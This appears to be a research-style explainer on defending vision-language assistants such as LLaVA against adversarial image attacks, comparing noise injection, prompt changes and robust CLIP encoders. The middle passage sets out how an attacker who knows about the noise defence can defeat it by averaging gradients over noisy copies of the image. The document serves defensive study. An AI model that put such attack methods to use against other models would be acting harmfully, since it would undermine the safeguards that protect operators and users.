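Adding random noise to each picture before encoding needs no training. Malik and colleagues found that it raised the scores of LLaVA with standard CLIP under attack from near zero to about the level of assistants with robust encoders.

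Noise works because an adversarial perturbation is a precise pattern that random changes easily disrupt, while the encoder's output for a clean picture hardly changes. The measured cosine similarity between the encoder's outputs for an attacked picture and its clean version rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as the noise increased. With the adversarially tuned robust assistant, it was about 0.95 at every noise level, so there was little damage for noise to undo.

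They describe the loss on clean pictures as minimal. That must depend on the strength of the noise, since standard CLIP handled heavy noise poorly in their own test of common image damage. Between the mildest and the most severe level of Gaussian noise, LLaVA's COCO score fell by 34% and its VQAv2 score by 19%. Neither score measures text reading, which noise would probably harm more because it hides thin strokes.

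The defence is weaker against attackers who know about it, because they can compute each gradient on many noisy copies of the picture and average the results. If a pixel's average gradient is 0.1 and noise gives single measurements a standard deviation of 1, one measurement has the right sign 54% of the time, the average of 100 has it 84% of the time, and the average of 400 has it 98% of the time. Noise therefore makes an attack take more computation but doesn't make it impossible.

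Malik and colleagues ran such an averaging attack, and the noise still helped substantially. But they recommend noise only when the attacker doesn't know what the operator does to the pictures. A robust encoder doesn't depend on such secrecy, because the published tests already assume that the attacker has its weights.

Changing the text prompt takes even less compute but protects a standard encoder even less. In *Robust-LLaVA*, putting an unrelated sentence before the caption request raised the COCO score under a 4/255 attack from 3.0 to 5.3 with standard CLIP and from 76.8 to 87.7 with AdvXL-G. The gain with AdvXL-G may only mean that the attack was suited to the original prompt.

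### Do the results carry over to newer assistants?

Nearly all these measurements come from LLaVA-1.5. Malik and colleagues also tested OpenFlamingo-7B, which is as old as LLaVA-1.5, and found that AdvXLCLIP-L beat standard CLIP and FARE⁴ on every task. But they report the average of the clean and attacked scores, so it's unclear how much clean performance the robust encoder loses. Wang and colleagues leave other designs to future work. R-Adapt has some results on the much newer Qwen3-VL, but the test is too easy to reveal a moderate loss of clean performance.

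The failures should generalize to other assistants better than the exact percentages. Adversarial tuning fails with a standard CLIP encoder, and adding a second encoder doesn't protect it, because an attacker can change CLIP's output at will. Any assistant whose encoder is as easy to fool should have the same problem, however good its language model is.

The size of the clean loss is harder to predict, partly because many newer assistants train the vision encoder together with the language model, so a robust CLIP encoder can't directly replace it. The developer would have to make the assistant's own encoder robust. FARE's method could in principle do this, since it needs only a frozen copy of the encoder and some pictures. But its training loss covers only the class token, which an encoder built for an assistant may not have. The training loss would then have to cover the patch vectors, which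 takes more memory.

The other reason is image size. InternVL3.5 takes images of 448 × 448 pixels, while the released FARE encoders were trained at 224 × 224. With patches of the size LLaVA uses, the larger image has 1,024 patches instead of 256, so adversarial fine-tuning would take at least four times as much computation per image. Letters in the same photograph would be twice as tall in pixels, so a robust encoder might lose less of its ability to read them. But people also give newer assistants denser material, such as full pages and charts, and these assistants read better to begin with, so they could lose more.

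A direct test would fine-tune the encoder of a current assistant with FARE's loss, at 2/255 and 4/255, and compare the assistant's scores on documents, charts and ordinary photographs before and after. If its document scores fell by much more than the quarter that LLaVA-1.5 loses on TextVQA, LLaVA-1.5 would be a poor guide to how much robust encoders lower the scores of current assistants.
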